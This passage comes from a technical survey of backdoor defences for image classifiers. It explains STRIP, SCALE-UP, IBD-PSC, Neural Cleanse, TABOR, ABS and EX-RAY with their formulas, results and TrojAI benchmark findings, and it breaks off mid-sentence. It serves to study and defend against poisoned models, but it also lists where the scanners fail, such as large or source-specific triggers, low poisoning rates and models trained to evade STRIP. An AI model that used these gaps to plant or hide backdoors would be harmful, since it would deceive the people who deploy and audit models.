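With N = 100, the model makes 101 predictions for every picture it classifies. Gao and colleagues kept this number down by increasing N only until the standard deviation of the clean scores levelled off. More overlays reduce the part of that spread caused by choosing overlays at random, but not the part caused by real differences between pictures. On GTSRB, N = 10 was enough to separate clean and triggered pictures completely. Processing the ten copies together added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed for an ordinary prediction, so classifying a picture took about 2.3 times as long with the check as without it.

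STRIP can detect a backdoor only when a picture carrying the trigger arrives. It can block that picture if the system waits for the result before acting, but the owner still has to tell real attacks from false alarms. If 10 of 100,000 incoming pictures carry the trigger and the false rejection rate is 1%, STRIP raises about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten triggered pictures, only about one flag in a hundred is genuine, so someone has to look through the rejected pictures for a recurring pattern.

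If a model's clean pictures score close to the maximum, its owner has grounds to reject it before deployment, without ever seeing the trigger. Gao and colleagues tested a model trained to defeat STRIP, and its triggered pictures scored about the same as its clean ones. However, its clean pictures all scored above 3 bits, near the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, while clean pictures in the ordinary attack with the same trigger averaged 1.11.

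### SCALE-UP multiplies the pixels

SCALE-UP keeps the idea of altering the input and watching for an answer that will not change, but it does not blend in other pictures. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum brightness. The score is the share of the five brightened copies that get the same label as the original:

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which the label of n · x equals the label of x) / 5

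SCALE-UP flags inputs with high scores. The defender needs only the predicted labels, so it works on a paid service that hides its probabilities. The basic version needs no clean images, while a second version uses clean images from each class to correct for classes whose predictions naturally stay the same when images are brightened. SCALE-UP doesn't overlay anything on the input, so the trigger doesn't have to survive being covered. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than STRIP on the BadNets patch, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.971. On triggers computed separately for each image, it reached 0.945, compared with 0.498 for STRIP. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP slows prediction by about 5% when the copies run as one batch.

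The method assumes that the model has overfitted its poisoned samples. Its supporting theorem applies in the limit where there are as many poisoned samples as clean ones, far more than most attackers use. Guo and colleagues warn that detection may degrade sharply if the attack success rate is low. They also report failures on MNIST and GTSRB, which they attribute to models overfitting simple clean images too.

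According to Hou and colleagues, the limit on brightness is another weakness of SCALE-UP. On a scale from 0 to 1, tripling pixel values of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 gives 0, 0.3, 1 and 1. Black and white pixels do not change, so a clean picture made mostly of them keeps its label and looks triggered. This may partly explain the trouble with MNIST, where the digits are nearly all black and white. Scaling can also turn a grey background white, which hides a white trigger and makes the triggered picture look clean. In Hou and colleagues' test with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP rejected 72.7% of clean pictures from the target class and 29.0% of those from other classes.

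With five copies, SCALE-UP's score can take only six values, which makes a strict false alarm limit hard to meet. *IDEA* (2026) adapted STRIP and SCALE-UP to AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, and set each threshold so that about 1% of clean steps would raise an alarm. So many clean steps had the highest possible SCALE-UP score that the threshold had to be set at the maximum, and the detector never raised an alarm. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% with any other kind. On sound recordings, *STEP* (2026) found SCALE-UP no better than guessing, because audio models usually normalise the volume of each recording, which undoes the multiplication. In the same paper, STRIP's area under the curve was above 0.99 for triggers that add the same sound to every recording.

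### IBD-PSC multiplies the model's parameters

IBD-PSC avoids the brightness limit by altering the model instead of the picture. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which bring signals to a common scale, multiply them by a learned number γ and add another, β. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last k of these layers. It increases k until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images (100 in the main tests). It then makes four more versions, each with one more altered layer than the last. The score is the average probability that the five versions give to the original model's label, and IBD-PSC flags the input if the score is above 0.9.

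The supporting proof assumes that each class's internal signals follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the attacker's target class has the widest one. Amplification pushes every signal outward, and far enough out, a signal most likely belongs to the class with the widest distribution. Clean pictures therefore switch to the target label, while triggered pictures keep it. By the same reasoning, clean pictures from the target class should also keep their label and cause false alarms, but in most tests they did not. With the patch trigger, IBD-PSC rejected only 0.2% of them. Against a backdoor triggered by a slight warp of the image, however, it rejected 69.2% of them, compared with 8.2% of clean pictures from other classes.

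Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the lowest area under the curve was 0.972 for IBD-PSC and 0.364 for STRIP. IBD-PSC also raised few alarms on models without a backdoor, rejecting 2% to 3% of pictures on CIFAR-10, about 6% on GTSRB and under 0.4% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. However, the defender needs the model's weights, which most paid services don't provide, and either enough memory for five altered models or enough time to run them in turn. Although IBD-PSC changes the model instead of the picture, Le and colleagues found that it still did no better than guessing against source-specific triggers.

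Class imbalance in the training data can also weaken all three screens. *RPP* (2026) compared them on models trained with increasingly imbalanced classes. In one attack setting, STRIP's detection rate fell from 98.5% with balanced classes to 18.6% at the greatest imbalance, while SCALE-UP's fell from 100% to 67.3% and IBD-PSC's from 99.4% to 51.7%. An owner who did not train the model may be unable to tell how balanced its training classes were.

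## Scanning a model by reconstructing triggers: Neural Cleanse

Unlike STRIP, Neural Cleanse can examine a model before it is deployed, by searching for a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to one label. Making a clean model give the same label to every picture usually requires changing a large part of each picture. If the model has an all-to-one backdoor with a patch trigger, a change the size of that patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore estimates the smallest change that works for each label and looks for a label whose change is unusually small.

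### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search, called trigger inversion, uses the formula for a triggered image given earlier, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t. The defender knows neither the mask m nor the pattern t, so the search has to find both. For each label y, it minimises the following over a set of clean images x:

ℓ(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · t)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives y a high probability. The L1 norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels, so a solid 4 × 4 patch has a norm of 16. Mask values can be fractional, so the search can adjust them gradually by gradient descent.

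The weight λ balances the two terms. If λ is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if it is too small, the mask stays bigger than it needs to be. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images get label y when the trigger is added.

### The anomaly index

The search produces one norm per label, and the anomaly index measures how far a label's norm lies from the rest:

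anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the norms and their median. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation if the norms are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label whose index is above 2 and whose norm is below the median.

Suppose a model with ten labels has norms of 20, 82, 85, 88, 90, 92, 95, 98, 101 and 104. The median is 91. The distances from it are 71, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and their median is 6.5. The first label's index is 71 / (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 7.4, far above the alarm level. The next smallest norm, 82, has an index of 0.9. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the first label a score of only 2.9, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

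According to Wang and colleagues, a label with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, assuming a normal distribution. That probability applies to one label, but the defender needs to judge the whole model. About 2.3% of normally distributed norms lie that far below the median by chance. If the norms were also independent, a clean model with ten labels would have about a 21% chance of at least one false flag, and a model with 43 labels about 63%. Real norms may not be normally distributed or independent, so only tests on clean models can establish the false positive rate.

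### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues poisoned four models with a white square in the bottom right corner, altering 10% to 20% of the training data. They also tested two face recognition models backdoored by neuron hijacking. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean versions were below 2. The two hijacked models came from the same clean model, so the tests covered only five different clean models. With no false alarms among five models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 45%.

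Neural Cleanse flagged the infected label every time. It also flagged 23 uninfected labels (1.8%) in the YouTube Face model and one in a hijacked model. These extra flags did not change the verdict on either model, but an owner could not tell from the flags alone which label the attacker had chosen.

The table covers the four poisoned models. PubFig and YouTube Face are sets of photographs of well-known people and frames from videos.

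| Model | Labels | Norm of real trigger | Norm of inverted trigger | Attack success | After repair with inverted trigger | After retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |

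In all four models, the inverted trigger appeared in the same place as the real one but was smaller. The model may not have learned the exact shape of the square, and the search removes any pixels that the backdoor does not need. An inverted trigger is therefore evidence of what the model responds to, but it only approximates the trigger the attacker used.

### Repairing the model

The inverted trigger can also help remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), put the inverted trigger on a fifth of these images and kept their correct labels. One pass of retraining on this set cut the real trigger's attack success to at most 6.7%. Clean accuracy fell most on GTSRB, from 96.5% to 92.9%. Retraining on clean images alone left attack success above 93%.

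Another option is to prune the neurons that respond most to the inverted trigger. On GTSRB, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced attack success to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. The same approach lowered the YouTube Face model's accuracy by 16 points, because that layer had only 160 neurons and many were used for both normal classification and the backdoor. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. In all four models, attack success fell below 1% and accuracy dropped by less than 0.8 points.

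An owner who cannot replace or retrain the model can use those neurons to screen inputs. At a false positive rate of 5%, a filter based on the neurons' average activation missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered pictures in each of the four models.

### A small trigger, one pattern for every class, and few infected labels

Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor's trigger covers few pixels, that one pattern works on pictures from every class, and that most labels are uninfected. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when each assumption fails.

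As the trigger gets larger, the infected label's norm approaches those of the other labels. On GTSRB, the index fell below 2 once the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The largest detectable trigger depends on the norms of the uninfected labels. These are usually higher when there are more classes, because it is harder to push every picture into one of them, so the method can detect larger triggers. The norm measures area, so a blending trigger counts as large even if it is faint. Complexity mattered less than size, since the method still detected squares of randomly coloured pixels.

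When many labels are infected, small norms are no longer unusual, because the median and MAD reflect the infected labels too. This happens even if the search has found every trigger correctly.

| Dataset | Largest trigger detected (share of image) | Most infected labels detected (share of labels) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18% | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 19% | 8 (19%) |
| YouTube Face | 39% | 375 (29%) |
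| PubFig | Not reported | 24 (37%) |

On GTSRB, the inverted triggers still resembled the real ones even when the anomaly index no longer raised an alarm, so a defender who also inspected the triggers could notice the same compact square under many labels. Wang and colleagues also repaired a GTSRB model with every label infected by retraining it on all the inverted triggers, which reduced average attack success to 2.8%. When one label has several triggers, Neural Cleanse flags the model, but each search finds only one of them. In a test with nine squares in different positions, three rounds of detection and repair reduced each trigger's attack success to below 5%.

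The standard search looks for one pattern that works on images from every class. The small trigger of a source-specific backdoor does not meet this requirement, because it works only on images from certain classes. The remedy is to run a separate search for each pair of source and target labels. Wang and colleagues found the backdoor this way in an MNIST model with one infected pair, but a model with 43 labels needs 1,806 searches instead of 43.

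### Failures with small patches

Neural Cleanse can fail even when the backdoor meets all three assumptions. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that it can never flag a model with two labels. Two norms are always equally far from their median, so each norm's distance from the median equals the MAD, and the anomaly index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67.

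The index is not much more reliable with three labels. Norms of 80, 90 and 92 have a median of 90 and a MAD of 2, which gives the first label an index of 3.4 and raises an alarm over an unremarkable difference. With so few labels, the index mostly depends on how close two of the norms happen to be.

Qiu and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on four large architectures, using CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and a trigger covering 3.5% of the image. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two combinations and passed both in the other five. In the deeper networks, the inverted trigger looked more like a picture of the target class than like the attacker's patch. One pair of models per combination is too few to estimate an error rate, but given failures in seven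 of the eight combinations, a pass is weak evidence that a deep network is clean.

Neural Cleanse did better in larger tests on patches. *TrojanZoo* (2020) reports an average index of 3.08 (standard deviation 0.65) over ten models with a BadNets patch. The average was above 2 for six of eight attacks, though one of those six averaged only 2.12. Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and two newer scanners on sets of ten poisoned models. The scanners detected successful BadNets attacks across different architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which use correct labels.

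### TABOR adds penalties to the search

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at the false triggers that trigger inversion produces. Some were very large or scattered over the image, and others covered the object that the model was supposed to recognise. TABOR keeps the loss ℓ from Neural Cleanse and replaces the single size penalty with four terms:

| Added term | What it discourages |
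|---|---|
| λ₁ · E(m) + λ₂ · E((1 − m) · t) | Large triggers |
| λ₃ · s(m) + λ₄ · s((1 − m) · t) | Scattered triggers |
| λ₅ · ℓ(true label, f((1 − m) · x)) | Triggers that hide the object |
| λ₆ · ℓ(y, f(m · t)) | Surplus pixels around the real trigger |

E is the sum of the L1 and L2 norms, and s is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The λ₅ term penalises a trigger if the model fails to recognise the picture when the trigger's area is blanked out. The λ₆ term penalises a trigger if the model doesn't predict y from the trigger alone.

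TABOR also stops comparing labels by mask norm alone. Its score for each inverted trigger is

log(area) + log(scatter) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

where a₁ is the share of pictures that the trigger sends to y, a₂ is the model's accuracy when the trigger's area is blank, and a₃ is the success rate when the model sees only the most important pixels. A low score is suspicious, and TABOR applies the same median-based outlier test to the scores.

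Guo and colleagues varied the trigger's size, shape and corner on GTSRB and on 50 classes of ImageNet. They report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and also flagged a clean GTSRB model, while TABOR correctly identified whether a model was backdoored, though it typically flagged some uninfected labels too. TABOR also recovered triggers more accurately. For an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner on GTSRB, its reconstruction overlapped the real trigger with an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse, where 1 is a perfect match.

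These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who detected white squares of similar size in the same corner on the same dataset. The comparison also favors TABOR, which assumes triggers are simple shapes or symbols in a corner. A sticker in the middle of a sign could hide the object and incur the λ₅ penalty. In the *TrojanZoo* tests, TABOR and Neural Cleanse performed almost equally. TABOR's average index for the BadNets patch was 3.26, and both methods averaged above 2 for the same six attacks. TABOR took about 70 minutes per model, compared with 30 for Neural Cleanse.

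### Choosing images, settings and running time

Wang and colleagues ran the search on training images in their main tests. When they repeated the tests with half of each test set, every infected model again scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. For PubFig, half the test set was only 325 pictures of 65 people. The pictures should resemble the ones the model was trained on, because the search can only find a change that works on the pictures it uses.

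Small changes to the settings seem to have little effect on detection. Wang and colleagues found that detection was not sensitive to the 99% success requirement, and Guo and colleagues saw almost no effect from moderate changes to the starting weights. However, repeated runs with the same settings can give different results.

The search adjusts λ until the inverted trigger works, so only the size of the mask can indicate a backdoor, not the trigger's success rate. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and got success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored models.

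Running time grows with the number of labels. On the YouTube Face model, each label took 14.6 seconds on one graphics card, and all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing the searches only for the 100 labels with the smallest norms and 100 random labels, which they needed to estimate the normal spread of norms. The index hardly changed, from 3.91 to 3.92.

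*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes a first step that takes less computation. It runs clean pictures through the model and keeps only the labels that often rank near the top of the model's outputs, even when they are wrong. For all-to-one backdoors, this reduced the 1,000 ImageNet labels to 20 without loss of accuracy. Narrowing the search matters most for source-specific backdoors, which require checking pairs of labels. At 14.6 seconds per search, checking every pair in the YouTube Face model would take about nine months.

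## Scanning a model by stimulating its neurons: ABS

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for every label, without using the network's internals to narrow down which labels are suspect. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) first looks for neurons that seem to control a label, then searches only for triggers that activate them. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) took the idea from experiments that stimulate parts of a living brain with an electric current and observe the response.

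ABS uses guidance from inside the network because a search without it can settle on the wrong pattern. In one CIFAR-10 model, the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target label was airplane. Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle in about 60% of runs and a pattern resembling a wing in the rest, depending on the random starting point.

Liu, Lee and colleagues expect one or a few neurons to represent the trigger, because training makes it a strong feature of the target label. If such a compromised neuron is active enough, the model outputs the target label whatever else is in the picture. Stimulating the neuron should therefore reveal the effect on any clean picture, so ABS can work with one picture per label.

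### From a clean picture to a verdict

1. Run a clean picture through the network and record the neurons' activations.
2. Choose one neuron, hold the others in its layer at their recorded values and vary its activation. Record how each label's output responds.
3. Repeat this for every neuron under test and every clean picture.
4. Rank the neurons by how far each one raises a single label on all the pictures, and keep the top ten as candidates.
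5. For each candidate, use about 30% of the pictures to search for a trigger that activates it, within a size limit.
6. Put the inverted trigger on the remaining pictures and measure the share that change to the target label.

Papers call the share in the last step REASR, the attack success rate of reverse-engineered triggers. Liu, Lee and colleagues propose comparing REASR with the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model and reporting a backdoor if REASR is an outlier. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code uses a fixed threshold of 88% instead. With ten pictures in total, each one changes the rate by at least ten percentage points.

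### The neuron stimulation function

The responses recorded in step 2 make up the neuron stimulation function. For one neuron and one clean image, Zᵢ(x) is the output for label i when the neuron's activation is x and the other activations in its layer are unchanged.

In networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, this function consists of straight segments joined at bends. ABS could in principle calculate every bend exactly, but with N neurons in each of k layers there may be up to Nᵏ bends. An exact version took hours on a complex network, so ABS samples the function at selected activations instead.

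It then calculates how far the neuron lifts each label. If x₀ is the neuron's activation on the unaltered picture,

lift(i) = the smallest value, over all pictures not labelled i, of [max Zᵢ(x) − Zᵢ(x₀)]

score = largest lift − second-largest lift

Taking the smallest value across images excludes neurons that affect only some of them. Subtracting the second-largest lift lowers the score of neurons that represent a feature shared by several labels.

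### Three neurons worked through

Suppose a defender is testing three neurons in a traffic-sign model, using clean pictures of a stop sign and a warning sign. The table shows the model's output for the speed-limit label. All three neurons have an activation of 0 on the clean pictures, so the first row shows the model's ordinary outputs.

| Activation | A, stop sign | A, warning sign | B, stop sign | B, warning sign | C, stop sign | C, warning sign |
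|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 80 | 13 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 2 | 3 |

Neuron A raises the output by 12 on the stop sign but by only 2 on the warning sign, so its lift is 2. Neurons B and C have lifts of 10 and 12. Suppose the next-largest lift for any label is 1 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C. Subtracting these from the lifts gives scores of 1, 2 and 11, so C is the clear candidate.

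If ABS had sampled only at 0, 40 and 80, C would have seemed to raise the output by 1. ABS reduces this risk by adding samples wherever three neighbouring points do not lie close to a straight line. It also staggers the sampling points for different labels, so that a bend in one label's curve can lead ABS to examine the others more closely.

### Inverting a trigger from a neuron

A high score shows what would happen if the neuron reached a certain activation, but there may be no picture that produces that activation. In one backdoored digit model, a clean neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation functions. The clean neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8 on any input, including triggered ones, which was too low to affect the label, while a triggered picture raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

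ABS therefore tries to produce the activation from the input. For each candidate, it adjusts a mask and a pattern to minimise

w₁ · (change in the other neurons) − w₂ · (candidate's activation) + w₃ · (mask size) − w₄ · (similarity to the original picture)

ABS adds a large penalty whenever the mask exceeds the size limit. Clean neurons tend to respond to the same parts of a picture as their neighbours, which makes them hard to activate alone. A compromised neuron responds more independently, because the trigger has to work on any picture.

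The same search can look for simple filters, which do not fit the formula that Neural Cleanse uses. ABS replaces each pixel with a weighted combination of its original value and the largest, smallest and average values in a small window around it. The weights are the inverted trigger. They are the same for every image, but the change they produce depends on the image. A filter alters the whole image, so ABS limits it with the similarity term instead of the mask size.

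This method covers filters that a single layer of such weights can describe, but not deep style triggers. Liu, Lee and colleagues tested it on the Instagram filters Nashville, which makes pictures yellowish, and Gotham, which makes them black and white with a blue tint.

### Results on 177 backdoored models

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other seven from earlier studies. In the models they trained, they used nine different triggers: five patches, two faint perturbations and the two filters. They poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data, except for the perturbations, which needed 50% to work. They gave ABS one clean picture per label.

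The inverted triggers' success rates were between 90% and 100% for every group of models trained for the study. The lowest rate for any downloaded model was 77%, for a traffic-sign detector with a bomb sticker as its trigger. The highest rate for a clean model was 80% on CIFAR-10, 65% on GTSRB and 20% on ImageNet, where there was only one clean model. Some of the highest rates for clean models came from inverted triggers that resembled antlers, a natural feature of the deer class.

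The next table compares ABS with Neural Cleanse on four CIFAR-10 architectures and three GTSRB architectures.

| Dataset | Trigger | ABS, one picture per label | Neural Cleanse, one picture per label | Neural Cleanse, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch or perturbation | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
| CIFAR-10 | Filter | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
| GTSRB | Patch or perturbation | 98–100% | 22–33% | 60–78% |
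| GTSRB | Filter | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

Liu, Lee and colleagues report detection rates for both methods but calculate them differently. They counted the models in which Neural Cleanse flagged the target label, whereas for ABS they averaged the success rates of the inverted triggers. An ABS rate of 98% therefore does not mean that ABS flagged 98% of the models, and the paper gives no false positive rate for the final verdicts. The gap between the scores of clean and backdoored models is better evidence. A threshold of 88% would have separated the published scores correctly except for the bomb sticker.

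The trigger size also favoured ABS. Most triggers covered about 6% of the image. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none that were larger. It had detected much larger triggers on GTSRB in its developers' tests.

ABS was faster than Neural Cleanse when there were many labels, since it does not run a separate search for each one. For one GTSRB architecture, ABS took about 4 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 4.4 hours. On a 110-layer network with CIFAR-10's ten labels, the two took nearly the same time, 21 and 23 minutes. On a face recognition model with 2,622 labels, ABS took about five hours, almost all of it spent stimulating neurons, and Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

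### Lower poisoning rates and other test sets

Qiu and colleagues ran the released ABS code on two architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with the same small patches as in their test of Neural Cleanse. Every backdoor succeeded on more than 99% of triggered pictures. ABS detected the backdoors only when half the training data was poisoned. At poisoning rates of 11% and 1.5%, the triggers it inverted from backdoored models worked about as well as those from clean models. They suggest the likely reason is that, with less poisoned data, each neuron changes less and the backdoor is spread over many neurons.

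This may conflict with the original evaluation, which included poisoning rates of 1% and 9%. Liu, Lee and colleagues give one score for each group of three rates, but they don't specify whether it is the average or the best of the three. If it is the best, the two sets of results agree, but an average of 100% would mean that the inverted trigger worked perfectly at every rate.

Other results also vary with the models tested. *BadBone* (2026) reports that ABS judged all six of its backdoored CIFAR-10 models clean. In the EX-RAY paper, Liu and colleagues report that ABS flagged 254 of 276 models with polygon patches and 260 of 276 with filters among the TrojAI programme's second-round models, but also raised hundreds of false alarms. The TrojAI tests used a different version of ABS. According to Liu's notes on the code, this version also rewards an inverted trigger directly for raising the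 target label's output, while the original search does so only indirectly, through the neuron.

### One neuron, one trigger, one size limit

ABS assumes that raising a single neuron's activation is enough to cause the misclassification. This assumption can hold even when a backdoor involves several compromised neurons, as long as one of them is sufficient. In the original tests, ABS found between two and eight compromised neurons per model on average, and a trigger inverted from one of them worked about as well as one inverted from all of them. ABS can miss a backdoor that needs several neurons together, as it did in Veldanda and Garg's test with a trigger made of two separate patches.

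ABS also assumes that each target label has only one trigger and that the trigger works on pictures from every class. If a trigger works only on stop signs, the smallest lift over all the pictures may be close to zero, so the compromised neuron never becomes a candidate.

The third assumption is that the trigger fits within the size limit. Liu, Lee and colleagues describe ABS as independent of trigger size, but their test on CIFAR-10 shows that this holds only if the limit is large enough. The table gives the inverted triggers' success rates on backdoored models.

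| Size limit | 2% trigger | 6% trigger | 14% trigger | 25% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The main evaluation of ABS used a trigger size limit of 6%, about the size of most of the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot match the limit to its size, and a large limit produces more false alarms.

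### Choosing layers, candidates and thresholds

Stimulating every neuron takes so long that users may test only some layers. If the compromised neurons are in the other layers, ABS inverts triggers from clean neurons and gets low success rates. Keeping too few candidate neurons has the same effect. Ten were enough in the main evaluation, but Liu, Lee and colleagues had to examine 40 to detect models they had trained to evade ABS. Because a clean model also gets low success rates, the user has to scan a model of the same architecture with a known backdoor and check that ABS finds it.

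The choice of weights in the search can also make ABS miss a backdoor. Changing w₂ or w₃ by factors of ten left the average success rate at 98%. But for filters, raising w₄ from its default of 10 to 100 reduced the rate to 25%, because the search then kept the picture too close to the original.

Too few pictures can cause the opposite error, because a pattern may flip all of them by chance. Retesting the inverted trigger on more clean pictures would expose this. Liu's notes recommend 50 pictures instead of 10 for more stable results on CIFAR-10. A defender with no pictures may be able to reconstruct one per label from the model. When Liu, Lee and colleagues tried this with 23 backdoored models of one architecture, only three scored below 80%.

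A fixed threshold is risky because clean models' scores vary with architecture and dataset. In one of Qiu and colleagues' comparisons, the highest score for a clean CIFAR-10 model was 58% with VGG16 and 21% with ResNet18. On GTSRB, the figures were 33% and 9%. A score of 50% would be unremarkable for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 but very unusual for ResNet18 on GTSRB.

Scores from similar models can help with the judgement. Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 30 models from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Among 15 that estimated age, one scored 88% and no other exceeded 57%, so they considered that model suspicious or at least faulty. Among 15 that classified gender, the highest score was 86%, but two others scored 80% or more. These scores may be high because there were only two labels, so many of the pictures may have had the target label before ABS added anything.

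ABS also needs an implementation that fits the model. According to Liu's notes, the original released code works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some architectures, and Veldanda and Garg could run it on only one of their attacks. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports many false positives from ABS on networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, because their responses lack the bends that ReLU produces. For object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture, Reese and colleagues report that scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

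## Removing false alarms from model scans: EX-RAY

Neural Cleanse and ABS flag a model when they find a small trigger, but clean models can have small triggers too. In a clean ImageNet model from a public collection, Liu and colleagues found a 25 × 25 pixel patch that made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch looked like parts of a junco, including its eyes and beak. It is a natural trigger, meaning that nobody planted it, and it works because the two birds look alike. A scanner that relies on trigger size cannot distinguish it from an attacker's patch.

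EX-RAY distinguishes false alarms from real backdoors by checking whether the trigger consists of the features that ordinarily separate the classes. If it does, EX-RAY discards the alarm.

### Whether a natural trigger is a false alarm

Liu and colleagues argue that natural triggers are inevitable and that a model's maker should not be blamed for them, but that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor. They also found natural triggers harder to remove when they retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on images carrying the inverted triggers. The average size of the trigger that a scanner could find rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. Accuracy fell by 1 percentage point in the backdoored models and by 2.8 points in the clean ones.

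*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, which several of EX-RAY's developers co-wrote, treats natural triggers as being as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit them without touching the training data. It reports at least one natural trigger in each of 56 clean models. One ImageNet model gave 93.8% of all validation images the same label when a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels was added. Reese and colleagues found weaker natural triggers in clean traffic-sign models from a later TrojAI round. Patches of the same form as TrojAI's triggers succeeded less than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Many of those models were trained to resist small changes to an image, which may explain part of the difference.

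EX-RAY would discard the junco patch as a false alarm. That is the right result for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, but a buyer who wants to know whether a sticker could fool the model would miss a real finding.

### TrojAI round 2 and the size bound

These alarms were common in the second TrojAI round, in 2020. Its training set had 552 clean and 552 backdoored models. Each model classified artificial traffic signs, which were coloured shapes with a symbol in the middle, pasted onto street scenes. In one clean model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in the symbol. ABS found a small patch resembling the target class's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model.

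The round's backdoors attacked one, two or all classes, according to *image classification aug2020*, the description from NIST, the US standards agency that ran the tests. A scanner therefore had to check pairs of classes, and a patch that turns one octagonal sign into another is much easier to find than one that works on every sign.

A high limit on trigger size makes false alarms more common. The planted polygon patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When the limit was high enough to allow the largest patches, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

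TrojAI's organisers started round 3 partly because of "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data" (*Round 3 is Now Live!*, 2020). They added adversarial training, in which a model also learns from images altered to fool it, to push similar classes further apart. At the same bound, ABS then raised fewer false alarms about patches. ABS's false positive rate was highest in round 4, where entrants got 2 to 5 clean images per class instead of 10 to 20, which made chance matches more likely. Planted triggers were also harder to find in round 4 because models could have several triggers, with conditions on when they work (TrojAI, *Round4 Is Now Live*, 2020).

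Adversarial training did not clearly solve the problem for other entrants. Using each team's best submission, Reese and colleagues counted the clean test models that at least half the teams misjudged, and found 2 of 72 in round 2, 11 of 144 in round 3 and 6 of 144 in round 4. The six in round 4 tended to have the strongest adversarial training. These counts do not establish that natural triggers caused the mistakes.

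### How EX-RAY compares features

EX-RAY works on neurons instead of pixels because the same feature can appear anywhere in a picture. In a convolutional layer, it treats each feature map, the grid of responses from one filter, as a single neuron.

1. Take a trigger that the other scanner found, with its victim class V and target class T.
2. Find the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between clean V images and clean T images, also swap the labels. Call this mask M₁.
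3. Do the same for V images without the trigger and V images with it, to get mask M₂.
4. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough.
5. Flag the model if any of its triggers is not natural.

To define the swap, split the network at the chosen layer, so that g(x) is the layer's output for image x and h turns that output into a label. A mask M gives each neuron a value between 0 (keep) and 1 (swap), with values in between mixing the two. For a victim image v and a target image w, the mask has to satisfy

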